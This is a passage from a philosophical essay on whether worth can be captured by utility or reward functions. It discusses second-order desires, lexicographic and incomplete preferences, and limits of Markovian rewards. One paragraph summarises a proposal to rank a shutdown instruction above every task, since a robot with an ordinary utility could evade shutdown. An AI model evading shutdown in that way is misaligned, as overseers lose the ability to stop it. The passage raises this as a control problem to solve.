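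| Outcome | Comfort moves her | Sympathy moves her | Duty moves her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Sends the letter | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Testifies | 0 | 30 | 80 |

Each column shows the ordering that belongs to one motive, and each row shows the meta-ranking, with duty highest. Comfort moves her at present, so she keeps quiet, which has the highest number in that column, 20. She would rather be moved by duty, the last column, because she would then testify and reach 80. A single function represents both her choice and her regret about the motive behind it. Jeffrey's smoker fits the same scheme, with four pairs instead of nine.

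A third level would not prevent this. If she also ranks her meta-rankings, the outcomes become triples and the theorem applies to those. The same holds for any finite number of levels.

However, deriving U takes more than a meta-ranking. From a meta-ranking alone, we can learn that she places duty above comfort, but not whether she would rather testify from comfort or keep quiet from duty. She must also compare such mixed cases and rank gambles on them. In effect, she decides how much of a better outcome she would give up for a better motive. Sometimes she can't avoid this decision, for example when she is offered a better-paid job among cynical colleagues who would make her more cynical. Someone who never faced such a choice could keep the two levels separate. Sen expected meta-rankings to have gaps, and someone whose meta-ranking has them may also violate completeness, in which case the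 theorem doesn't apply.

Fabella (2010), in *A Multi-Level Choice Theory*, builds such an exchange into an economic model. His agents choose what to buy and what type of agent to be, and they trade private well-being against social well-being in groups whose norms they follow to varying degrees. Although they choose their own characters, they do so by weighing, just as Taylor's simple weigher weighs lunch against a swim.

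### An agent that picks its own goals

A recent proposal in reinforcement learning has the same two-level structure. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goals instead of receiving them from a designer.

The lower level is an ordinary Markov decision process, except that it has no fixed reward function. The agent picks one state g as its goal, then gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state and 0 everywhere else. Once the goal is fixed, the value of a state is the discounted return the agent can expect from there.

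The upper level is a second decision process, in which each action is a choice of goal. Each state is a pair (g, ω), where g is the current goal and ω is the "agent state", the internal features that affect the choice of the next goal. A meta-policy gives the probability of choosing each goal. Gershman calls the value function of this process a subjective function because it depends on features of the agent, whereas a designer's reward function scores every agent by the same rule.

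If the agent picked goals by ordinary value, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach. Gershman wants a goal to lose its attraction once the agent has mastered it, so he proposes expected prediction error as the subjective function. At each step, the agent compares its reward and new expectations with what it expected before:

prediction error = reward + γ × estimated value of next state − estimated value of this state

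It then adds up the errors it expects in future, discounting later ones. In this sum every later estimate occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those estimates cancel. If the agent's estimates stay fixed and bounded during the calculation, only two terms remain:

expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

Suppose a robot in a maze can aim for one of three rooms. It knows the way to the first, whose true and estimated values are both 0.9. The second has a true value of 0.6, but the robot estimates it at only 0.2. The third is behind a locked door, and both its values are 0. The expected prediction errors are 0, 0.4 and 0, so the robot heads for the second room. Once it has learned to expect 0.6 there, that error also falls to 0, and the robot no longer has a reason to choose that room.

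The rule also prevents an agent that can choose its own rewards from gaining by making every state rewarding and staying where it is. The agent would then expect high rewards everywhere, so its prediction errors would fall to 0.

This agent chooses which goal will motivate it, as a person with second-order volitions does, using a standard that comes from none of the goals. But that standard is how much pleasant surprise, or positive prediction error, the agent can expect from pursuing a goal. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs, as an example of how persistently people pursue arbitrary goals. If the expected prediction error were the same for both, the agent would have no reason to choose learning to set broken bones over visiting one more pub.

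Gershman lists five criteria for a good subjective function. It should lead the agent to cover many goals and to move on quickly to achievable ones. It should also reuse computations the agent already performs, resist self-deception, and not depend on how the designer describes the states. Worth isn't on the list, which is reasonable in a theory of open-ended learning. He notes that, in a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other within the framework. Anyone who wanted the agent to prefer worthy goals would have to write a function that scores worth, and the two-level structure doesn't help in finding one.

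Gershman also remarks that any such process can be rewritten as a "flat", single-level one. The modeller adds the current goal and the agent state to the description of the environment, and choosing a goal becomes one more action. For example, a modeller can treat an animal's hunger as part of its environment, though we normally think of hunger as a property of the animal. This is the same collapse as in the witness's table, with a goal in place of an ordering.

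Gershman keeps the two levels partly because they reduce computation. In a building with 100 rooms, any of which could be the goal, the flat process has 10,000 combinations of position and goal. Once the agent has settled on a goal, it only has to consider 100 positions, so it can alternate between choosing a goal and pursuing it. The drawback is that it may stick with a bad goal for too long, as people also do. However, Gershman cites work suggesting that stubbornness can be useful when many goals compete for attention. He also considers the two-level model psychologically plausible.

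### What the single function leaves out

Flattening preserves every choice a perfect optimiser would make. It also preserves more than the first table of the witness's utilities did, since U(x, p) includes her wish to have a different motive. However, it does not record where the numbers came from.

Each of the nine numbers above is the sum of a number for an ordering's worth and a number for how satisfying an outcome is when that ordering moves her. We gave comfort 0 for worth, sympathy 30 and duty 60. The three outcomes under comfort received 20, 10 and 0 for satisfaction. Another woman might give comfort 35 for worth but find living by it wretched, so that her satisfactions are −15, −25 and −35. Her sums in the comfort column are again 20, 10 and 0. If everything else is the same, the two women share one utility function and would make the same choices, even though the first considers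 comfort the least worthy of the three orderings and the second places it above sympathy.

This matters more for Sen's proposal than for Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's second level already consists of preferences, so merging it with the first loses nothing. Sen's moral meta-ranking orders preferences by how moral they are. To merge it, we first have to replace "this ordering is more moral" with "she would prefer to be moved by this ordering", and the two can differ. A man may consider saintliness the highest way to live and still be relieved that he is not a saint. A ranking of preferences can therefore express worth as long as it remains separate. Once it is merged, we can no longer distinguish the judgement of worth from the other influences on choice.

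Asking the two women which motive was baser would reveal a difference that their choices, like Ruth's and Clara's, don't show. Sen wanted economists to collect this kind of evidence.

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) make a related complaint in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*. In their view, economists who enlarge the set of outcomes until an agent looks like a utility maximiser often misdescribe how the agent decides. The paper represents a goal as a higher-order function in the mathematical sense, a function that takes another function as its input. The input is the decision context, which links each action to its outcome, and the output is the set of outcomes the agent finds good in that context.

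In the witness's case, the method can distinguish between two contexts in which she could either keep or lose her job. Keeping the job can satisfy her goal if testifying would save it, while losing the job can satisfy her goal if only silence would save it. The method therefore captures part of her judgement without a second level, because it takes into account how she would keep her job. But "higher-order" here describes the function's input, and an agent with such a goal need not assess the goal itself.

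### Watson's objection

Even if a model keeps its two levels apart, we can ask why the upper one should have any authority. Gary Watson put this question to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is still a desire, so it only adds another side to the conflict. The smoker wants a cigarette and wants not to act on that desire, but this doesn't explain why the second desire represents his own view and the first doesn't. He might be a wanton about his second-order desires, with no view on which of them should prevail. If we appeal to a third-order desire, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end.

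Merging the levels into one function supports Watson, because the upper level then has no special position and affects choice only through the sizes of the numbers. Adding 100 to every number in the comfort column would give an equally consistent utility function for a woman who wants comfort to move her. Gershman's agent faces the same objection. It assesses its goals by expected prediction error but has no standard for assessing expected prediction error itself, because the designer ended the regress there.

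Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971. He argued that a person can identify himself decisively with one of his first-order desires, and that this commitment settles the matter at every higher level. Watson thought this arbitrary, since a person may also stop asking questions because he is tired or stubborn.

Frankfurt gave a better answer in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared the person to someone checking a sum. We can check a calculation, check the check, and so on indefinitely, but it is not arbitrary to stop once we are confident that further checking would give the same result. Similarly, a person commits himself wholeheartedly when he has no reservations and expects no further reflection to change his mind. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt added that a wholehearted person is satisfied with his desires, meaning that he has no active interest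 in changing them. This lack of interest is not a further desire that would itself need endorsement, so the regress doesn't start again.

The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. Repeated checks support the answer to a sum because the sum has a correct answer regardless of what anyone thinks. If there is no comparable standard for desires, agreement between levels shows only that a person's attitudes are stable. A bully who enjoys frightening people, is glad that he enjoys it and has no wish to change is wholehearted too. In a formal model, we could make the witness wholehearted by having each level put the ranking below it first, but this would work as well for comfort as for duty.

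Frankfurt could accept all of this, because he wanted to explain what makes a desire a person's own, and a wicked desire can be fully a person's own. Wholeheartedness is a serious answer to that question, but it fails as an account of worth because it would make the contented bully's desires worthy.

### Watson's two systems

Watson's alternative does without higher-order desires. He distinguished a person's valuational system from his motivational system. The first consists of the considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, lead him to judge what is best to do all things considered. The second consists of the considerations that move him to act. In one of Watson's examples, a squash player who is losing badly has a strong desire to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he may see no value at all in doing so. Watson took the idea from Plato, who treated reason and appetite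 as separate sources of motivation.

Watson also argued that people who deliberate usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to win. If they then want one desire to prevail, it is because of their answer. If he is right, worth is a second ranking of the same options that the agent's desires rank. Jeffrey and Sen started with a ranking of preferences, which would follow from this second ranking.

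This suits much of what the witness thinks about, such as the trial and the people who lost their savings, but it suits her verdict on her motive less well. She judged that keeping quiet *out of fear* was cowardly, and a ranking of options can include that verdict only if it distinguishes options by their motives. Watson later conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they don't judge best, because it is fun or exciting. What a person values therefore doesn't always settle where he stands. This counts against Watson's account of freedom, but not against using his valuational system to represent worth, because people can judge a thing worthier without wholeheartedly pursuing it.

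Watson's proposal can be modelled as two functions over the same options and a rule that determines the agent's choice from them. Suppose the witness's valuation assigns 70 to testimony and 10 to silence, while her motivation assigns 50 to testimony and 80 to silence. If motivation alone determines her choice, she stays silent. If her valuation also counts, with weight k, testimony scores 50 + 70k and silence scores 80 + 10k, so she testifies when k is greater than 0.5.

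But if k is constant, the weighted sum is itself a single utility function, and an observer who sees only the witness's choices doesn't need two functions to explain them. The second function would matter to someone who could look inside the agent. With k at 0.3, the witness keeps quiet but separately judges silence to be the worse option.

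## Which judgements of worth cannot be put on a single scale?

Adding valuation to motivation with a constant weight puts everything on one scale, so enough comfort outweighs any given amount of honesty. The witness may hold instead that no amount of comfort makes up for a lie, or that two of her loyalties can't be ranked against each other at all. Taylor used similar language in *Sources of the Self* (1989), where he described some goods as incomparably more important than others. Economists and computer scientists have proved that a single number can't represent either attitude. If worth consisted in such attitudes, no ordinary utility function or reward function could express it.

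### Honesty before any amount of comfort

Suppose the witness puts honesty strictly first. Between two gambles, she takes the one that gives her the higher chance of telling the truth, and she considers comfort only if the chances are equal. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries order words by their second letters only when their first letters are the same.

Her order can't be put on a single scale by giving honesty a very large weight, because every finite weight ranks some gambles wrongly. If telling the truth counts for 1,000 and a unit of comfort for 1, a 0.0005 chance of telling the truth with no comfort has an expected value of 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5. A certain unit of comfort with no chance of telling the truth has an expected value of 1. The scale therefore gives comfort the higher value, although she ranks honesty first. A weight of a million would get this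 pair right, but it would fail if the chance of telling the truth were 0.0000005. In general, a weight of W fails whenever that chance is above zero but below 1/W.

A witness might prefer telling the truth in comfort to telling it without comfort, and prefer both to a comfortable lie. If a gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes carries any chance of the lie, she prefers the middle outcome. If it carries none, she prefers the gamble, because it is certain to give her the best outcome. No probability makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity and no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can represent them.

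Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some lexicographic orders can't be represented by numbers, even when there are no gambles and the numbers only have to get the ranking right. Suppose honesty and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, and a little more honesty beats any amount of comfort. At every level of honesty, full comfort must get a higher number than no comfort, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because more honesty always gets a higher number. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of honesty. That is impossible, because Georg Cantor had proved that fractions can be listed one after another, while the points on a continuous line can't.

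Debreu's proof depends on continuous amounts. If honesty and comfort each came in ten grades, from 0 to 9, we could write the two grades side by side as a number from 0 to 99, and these numbers would rank all the combinations correctly. The problem returns with gambles, because the chance of telling the truth varies continuously even when honesty comes in grades.

Also in 1954, Melvin Hausner studied preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, without requiring continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem that preferences satisfy these three axioms exactly when they have a utility that is a list of numbers, or vector. To compare two gambles, the agent averages each number over the outcomes, as before, and prefers the gamble with the higher average at the first place in the list where they differ. If continuity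 also holds, one number is enough.

Hausner's theorem implies that someone who rejects the single scale but accepts the other three axioms must put one thing before any amount of another. If the witness would lie for 500 units of comfort but not for 499, her strong preference for honesty still fits on a single scale.

The later numbers in the list also carry less information than they seem to. Suppose a witness assigns the utility (1, 3) to honest testimony and (0, 5) to a lie, where the first number represents honesty and the second comfort. Adding ten times the first number to the second gives (1, 13) and (0, 5), and the new lists rank all gambles as the old ones did. The second number therefore compares gambles only when they are equally honest, so the witness's preferences don't determine whether she is more comfortable telling the truth or lying.

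### Two rewards instead of one

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to decisions over time. To his three axioms they add memorylessness, which says that an event doesn't change the agent's preferences between possible futures, unless it is a final event after which all futures are equally good. Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when their utility unrolls step by step:

u(e, then h) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(h)

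The formula looks like the one for ordinary rewards, with e as the present event, but u and r are now lists of numbers, and Γ (capital gamma) is a grid of multipliers instead of a single discount. Replacing memorylessness with temporal γ-indifference, with the same factor for every event, reduces the grid to one discount factor.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the lists are, so Shakerinava and colleagues consider an agent for which one outcome is infinitely bad. Under their axiom "Safety First", any gamble with some chance of this outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. If all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold for the remaining outcomes, two numbers are enough: the chance of avoiding the terrible outcome, and the expected utility if the agent avoids it. For the witness, the terrible outcome could be lying under oath. She then prefers a plan with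 a 1% chance of a lie and 10 units of comfort to a plan with a 2% chance and 90 units. If two plans each have a 1% chance of a lie, she takes the more comfortable one.

Giving up continuity changes surprisingly little mathematically. A finite process with discounts below 1 still has a policy that is best from every starting state and prescribes a fixed action in each state. This can fail when the agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit, because the best policy may then depend on where the agent starts and may need to randomise. Engineers can therefore build absolute priority into a reinforcement learning agent, provided they give it two reward signals.

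Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose using such priorities to keep AI systems under control, by ranking an instruction to shut down above every other task. A robot with an ordinary utility function could evade shutdown if finishing its task were valuable enough. A lexicographic utility function prevents this because no task, however valuable, can outweigh the instruction. The proposal doesn't require the robot to regard obedience as noble, and the mathematics would be the same if it did.

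Strict priority is awkward in daily life because the witness would hardly ever take comfort into account. Comfort would matter only when her options carried exactly the same chance of her telling a lie. Such ties hardly ever occur, since almost everything she does slightly changes that chance, including taking a job with more meetings or having a second glass of wine. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that an agent can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

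A natural remedy is to allow some slack. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent first keeps every policy whose total for the first reward is within a set distance of the best, then chooses among these by the second reward. Suppose the witness has three policies, with honesty totals of 100, 96 and 92 and comfort totals of 10, 20 and 30, and she allows a slack of 5. She keeps the first two and chooses the second for its comfort. If the first policy becomes unavailable, the best honesty total is 96, so she keeps the second and third and chooses the third. Losing a policy she had not chosen has changed her choice, which no fixed ranking of the three could explain. Slack makes the priority workable, but the agent no longer maximises utility, whether utility is expressed as one number or several.

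### What one reward function can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward function can replace several. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected totals for each reward. A single reward function expresses such a rule if it depends only on the present state and action and ranks all policies in the same order. Their main theorem is that if any single reward function expresses a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single reward function therefore cannot express a rule that ranks policies differently from every weighted sum. This excludes three familiar ways of combining goals, except in degenerate cases.

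| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first total, with later totals breaking ties | Only if all the rewards that distinguish between policies at all rank them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the totals | Only if one reward's total is never higher than any of the others |
| Satisficing | By how many totals reach their thresholds | Only if no threshold separates one policy from another |

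The argument about gambles also applies to a lexicographic ranking that puts honesty first and uses comfort only to break ties. A policy can randomise, so it can trade an arbitrarily small chance of honesty for more comfort. A weighted sum must give comfort some positive weight to break ties, but any such weight makes the sum favour some of these trades, all of which the lexicographic ranking rejects.

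A max-min agent scores a policy by the lowest of its expected totals. Suppose one policy gives the witness an honesty total of 10 and a kindness total of 2, and another gives her 2 for honesty and 10 for kindness. Both policies score 2. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her expected total is 6 for each value, so the toss scores 6. Under a single reward function, the toss is worth the average of the two policies, so it can't rank above both.

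Someone could object that the toss only leads to one of two lopsided lives, and that she should look for the weaker side after the toss. Preferences of this kind have an ordinary utility function, in which the utility of a whole life is the lower of its totals for kindness and honesty. But a reward for a single step still can't express them unless the present state records whether she has so far been less kind or less honest, because that determines whether one more kind act raises the lower total.

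The satisficing case is the easiest to prove. Suppose the threshold for honesty is 5 and three policies have honesty totals of 4, 5 and 9. The satisficing rule treats 5 and 9 as equally good and both as better than 4. No weight on honesty can reproduce this ranking, because any nonzero weight gives 5 and 9 different rewards, and a weight of zero gives 4 and 5 the same reward. A threshold resembles the line between decent and base conduct, which we couldn't find in the witness's utility function. A satisficing agent has such a line, but somebody still has to decide where to draw it.

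### Where a large weight is enough

Skalse and Abate's theorem is about the order of all policies. A single reward that cannot reproduce that whole order may still pick out the best policies. Suppose the witness can testify, keep quiet and keep her job, or keep quiet and resign. Scored for honesty and comfort, these options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). With a weight of 1,000 on honesty and 1 on comfort, their totals are 1,000, 1 and 0, so testifying ranks first on the single scale, as it does in the lexicographic order.

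The scale and the lexicographic order both put testifying at the top, but the scale still misranks some of the inferior policies. A policy of testifying with probability 0.0005, and otherwise keeping quiet and resigning, scores 0.5, while keeping quiet and keeping her job scores 1. The lexicographic order ranks these two the other way round.

The same is true of any finite decision process. It has finitely many policies that don't randomise, and at least one of the best policies is among them. There is therefore a definite gap in honesty between the most honest of these policies and the next most honest, and a largest difference in comfort between any two. If the weight on honesty exceeds the largest difference in comfort divided by the gap in honesty, no gain in comfort makes up for a loss of honesty. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves a more general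 version of this for linear programs, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum under linear constraints. It shows that a sufficiently large weight picks out exactly the same solutions as the lexicographic order, and gives a formula for how large the weight must be. This result covers finite decision processes with discounting, because finding the best policy in one is a linear program.

Skalse and Abate chose the stricter test because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complicated environment. A robot in a factory will end up with one of the inferior policies, so it matters whether the reward ranks those correctly. The designer also has to know the smallest gap in advance, because a weight large enough in one courtroom may be too small in another, where the witness has an option with a tiny chance of revealing the truth. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler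 scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

An appendix by Skalse and Abate shows that a set of policies can be exactly the best ones under some reward only if we can define the set by listing the permitted actions for each state and accepting every policy that uses only those. A reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other then makes exactly those policies the best. This condition excludes tasks such as always walking in the same direction, where any direction will do. It also excludes making the only best policy one that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because any reward that makes this policy best makes every other way of playing equally good.

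This result matters more to the question of worth than the impossibility theorems do. A designer who knew what a decent witness would do in every state could write a single reward that makes exactly that conduct best. In a known environment, then, the single scale doesn't prevent an agent from acting well. But the designer would have to judge every state first, and the agent would receive only the resulting verdicts.

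### What the agent could have done

Such a list is tied to one environment, which is a problem for a judgement like the witness's because it depends on what else she could have done. Her silence is cowardly only if she could have spoken, so it isn't cowardly if the judge has cleared the court or she has lost her voice. Similarly, in Broome's example, Maurice's staying at home is cowardly only when he could have gone to the mountains.

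Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, meaning that they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started, whether or not it does so. A modal reward function also takes the workings of the environment as an input. They prove that in any given environment some ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way as the modal one, but that no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment, unless the extra input makes no real difference. To write the ordinary version for each environment, the designer would have to work out by hand which states allow a return.

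This limitation is more relevant to judgements of worth than absolute priority is, because people can't recognise someone's cowardice, generosity or restraint without knowing what else that person could have done. But it is still a limitation on which facts a reward can depend on. An agent that keeps its way home open needs facts about what is possible, but it needn't see anything admirable in keeping it open.

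### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Judgements that give one value absolute priority over another violate continuity. Other judgements seem to violate completeness, because they leave some pairs of options unranked. As Abel and colleagues note, a reward function can't encode a goal in which happiness and justice are incomparable, because it scores both on the same scale.

The best-known argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal is the philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out with Chang's example of a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. The chooser has tasted both, cares only about taste and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. The plain pie and the sorbet therefore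 aren't equally tasty, because if they were, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet.

The argument also works for higher-stakes choices. Suppose the witness loses her job after the trial and gets two offers, one from a charity that helps people recover stolen savings and one from a school that needs a teacher. She admires both kinds of work and can't say that either is better. The charity then adds £500 a year. She would like the extra money but still can't say that the charity's offer is better, so the two offers weren't equally good before.

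Chang concludes that such options are "on a par". She thinks we can compare them, which distinguishes parity from incomparability, but that neither is better and they aren't equal. Parity isn't transitive. The charity's offer with the £500 is on a par with the school's, and the school's is on a par with the charity's offer without the £500, but the charity's offer is plainly better with the money than without it.

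The small-improvement argument doesn't prove that parity exists, because there are other possible explanations for the witness's answers. A sceptic can reply that she has an exact ranking and doesn't know it. Chang chose taste to block this reply, since people seem to be authorities on how things taste to them. But a person can be much better at comparing like with like. She may notice at once that cream improves a pie and still be unable to detect a larger difference between a pie and a sorbet. Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which offer is better. The argument does show that the witness's considered preferences, as she can report them, don't fit a single utility function, and the sceptic has no independent evidence of a hidden one.

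Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked can still be represented precisely. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that when such preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, a set of utility functions represents them. One gamble is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. For the witness, two functions can illustrate this, one giving more weight to justice and the other to children.

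| Offer | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 70 | 50 |
| Charity with £500 more | 71 | 51 |
| School | 50 | 70 |

Both functions rank the charity's offer higher with the extra £500 than without it, so she prefers the higher offer. They disagree about whether the school's offer is better than either version of the charity's, so she has no preference between the school and the charity. Improving the charity's offer by 25 would raise it to 95 and 75, above the school on both functions, and she would then prefer the charity. Her lack of preference therefore has limits, which supports Chang's claim that the witness can compare the two offers. But the table would look the same for someone who considered the offers incomparable within those limits.

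Ignoring such gaps can mislead a system that learns from people's choices. Developers of language models often show people two answers, make them pick the better one, and fit a single scale to the results. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look partly irrational to the system, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. The system then treats a gap in her preferences as unreliable judgement.

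### The money pump and the reply to it

The standard argument that a rational agent can't have such gaps is the money pump. Suppose the witness has accepted the charity's offer with the additional £500. The school then offers her the teaching job. She doesn't prefer the charity's offer to the school's, so she can switch without going against her preferences, and she does. The charity then invites her back, but without the £500. She doesn't prefer the school's offer to this one either, so she switches again. She now has an offer she considers worse than her first, although neither switch went against her preferences. An exploiter could charge her to restore the £500 and then repeat the sequence.

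Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, answers that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When the witness left the charity, she turned down its offer with the £500. The new offer is worse than that, so she refuses it and stays at the school. She loses nothing by her own standards and doesn't have to fill any gap in her preferences.

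The rule makes her choice depend on the past. Another woman with the same preferences, who had never had the better offer, could leave the school for the charity without breaking the rule. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms, relies on the principle that only the options still open to an agent should affect what it is rational to choose. But people who keep promises or show gratitude also let the past affect their choices, and we don't usually think them irrational. Thornley's reply succeeds against the pump because the pump was meant to show that the witness would lose by her own standards.

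An observer could still fit a complete ranking to her choices, with the school first, the better charity offer second and the worse one last. If she had ignored the school's call, her choices would have fitted a ranking with the better charity offer first, but she held neither ranking before she chose.

### Commitment

The rule keeps the witness from losing money but doesn't settle which job she should take. Chang believes that people can settle such choices by making a commitment. She distinguishes given reasons, which rest on facts outside the chooser, from will-based reasons, which the chooser creates. If the two jobs are on a par according to the given reasons, the witness can commit herself to the charity's work, and this commitment is then a reason for choosing it. She can also drift, which means taking the job without committing herself to it.

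Chang avoids Taylor's objection to Sartre because she thinks both jobs give the witness reasons before she chooses, and commitment only adds to them. For the same reason, commitment can't make a base option worthy. The witness couldn't make cowardly silence the right choice by committing to it, since the given reasons are against it.

Goodman uses Chang's view to argue that AI systems can't resolve hard choices. He says every application of machine learning needs an objective function that reduces success to one number, and options on a par have no such numbers. His main example is a hiring algorithm, whose designers have to define fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three plausible conditions of fairness are in general incompatible. Goodman argues that some of the rival definitions are on a par, so somebody must commit to one, and only people, as moral agents, can do that.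 He thinks leaving the decision to a machine would be wrong as well as impossible.

The argument about numbers is weak, because programmers can give an agent a set of utility functions instead of one. When the functions disagree, the agent could pick one at random and delete the others, and from then on it would choose like someone who had committed herself. Goodman could reasonably answer that the program has merely drifted, but then the obstacle lies in what commitment is rather than in how many numbers the agent uses.

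Goodman also moves too quickly from how a system learns to what it becomes. Developers may train a policy with a single reward, but the trained policy can still have gaps in its preferences, just as it can pursue something other than reward. He has good grounds for saying that maximising a given number isn't the same as committing oneself, but he hasn't shown that no AI system could commit itself. His moral claim is more convincing, because people may have a duty to decide for themselves what counts as fair even if a machine could decide it for them.

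### An addict with absolute priorities

An addict might always take the gamble with the higher chance of getting his drug, and consider money, health and company only when the chances are equal. This is an extreme case, since real addicts usually respond to prices and risks, but his preferences are consistent. They satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, so by Hausner's theorem he needs a utility with more than one number, with the drug first. The same mathematics describes the witness, with honesty in place of the drug and comfort in place of everything else.

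But this addict thinks the drug is worthless. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he hates his craving and wishes he could resist it. So absolute priority is not sufficient for worth. It isn't necessary either, because the witness can judge honesty far worthier than comfort and still tell a small lie to spare a dying friend a night of pain. She is then willing to trade some honesty for comfort, and her preferences may fit on one scale, but she still judges honesty to be higher.

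A defender of priority could answer that we have looked at the wrong ranking. The drug comes first in the ranking the addict acts on and last in the one he uses to judge his life, and perhaps only the second has to be lexicographic. But we count the second as a ranking by worth because he judges his life by it, whether or not it is lexicographic. He might even judge on an ordinary scale, with the drug at 0 and his daughter's trust at 90.

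Incomparability doesn't amount to a judgement of worth either. Someone can be unable to choose between pie and sorbet without thinking that one or the other is noble, and the witness had no difficulty comparing courage with comfort when she called her silence cowardly. Even together, priority and incomparability aren't enough. Suppose the addict craves two drugs, puts both before everything else and can't rank one above the other. No single utility function represents his preferences, yet he despises both drugs. If we asked him why, he would talk about the money he stole from his mother and the years he can't remember, and those reasons don't appear in how he ranks his options or in which ones he can't rank.

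## Can the reasons that make a goal worthy be put into the model?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to represent reasons like the addict's by modelling why an agent prefers one option to another, so that preferences are an output of the model rather than an input.

### Preferences built from properties

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, object that standard decision theory treats an agent's most basic preferences as fixed. On that theory, new information can change what she expects a plan to lead to, but not how she ranks fully described outcomes. Yet people do change these rankings. One of Dietrich and List's examples is a businessman who survives a plane crash and then prefers a life devoted to charity to one spent maximising his income.

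In Dietrich and List's theory, options have properties, and only some of these motivate the agent at any given time. They leave open what makes a property motivating. Having the concept of the property may be enough, or the agent may need to grasp vividly what it involves, or it may have to hold her attention. For instance, a politician may know that a policy leads to war but give this no weight because he doesn't understand what a war is like.

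Two axioms connect properties with preferences. Under Axiom 1, an agent is indifferent between two options if exactly the same motivating properties are true of both. Under Axiom 2, if further properties start to motivate her but none of them is true of either option, her preference between the two stays the same. For example, someone who begins to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux shouldn't change his ranking of two restaurants that serve no wine.

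Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms, whatever happens to motivate her, exactly when a single "weighing relation" generates them all. The weighing relation ranks bundles of properties, and her preferences follow from it:

she weakly prefers x to y ⇔ {motivating properties of x} ≥ {motivating properties of y}

The theorem also assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate her, so can the set of properties they share.

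Suppose x and y have bundles S and T in one state of mind, and two other options, x′ and y′, have the same bundles in another. We drop every property that motivates her in only one of these states. All the properties in S and T motivate her in both, so x and y have none of the properties dropped from the first state, and x′ and y′ have none of those dropped from the second. By Axiom 2, neither preference changes. In the single state of mind that remains, x has the same motivating properties as x′, and y the same as y′. By Axiom 1 she is indifferent within each of these pairs, so she must rank x and y as she ranks x′ and y′, which means that her preferences depend only on the bundles.

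### How the witness comes to prefer testifying

At first the witness thinks only about telling the truth and keeping her job. Silence has the bundle "keeps her job", and testifying and losing her job has the bundle "tells the truth". Suppose her weighing relation ranks "keeps her job" above "tells the truth", and "tells the truth" above "keeps her job and is cowardly". She therefore prefers silence. Then she realises that keeping quiet would be cowardly, and this starts to motivate her. The bundle for silence becomes "keeps her job and is cowardly", which ranks below "tells the truth", so she now prefers to testify even though her weighing relation hasn't changed.

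Dietrich and List extend the theory to gambles. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility in each state of mind, and that for every possible bundle there is an option with exactly those properties. If her preferences satisfy versions of the two axioms for gambles, one function W gives each bundle a number, and the utility of an outcome is the number for its motivating properties. The utilities we gave the witness before and after she thought about cowardice can both come from the same W:

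| Outcome | Truth and job motivate her | Cowardice motivates her too |
|---|---|---|
| Testifies, keeps her job | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps quiet out of fear, keeps her job | 80 | 30 |
| Testifies, loses her job | 60 | 60 |
| Keeps quiet out of fear, loses her job | 0 | −50 |

At the same odds as before, testimony has an expected utility of 64 in both columns, while silence drops from 80 to 30. When we wrote cowardice into her outcomes earlier, we just replaced one utility function with another. Now W connects the two, and the change happens because she noticed something about her silence. Within either state of mind, she is an ordinary utility maximiser.

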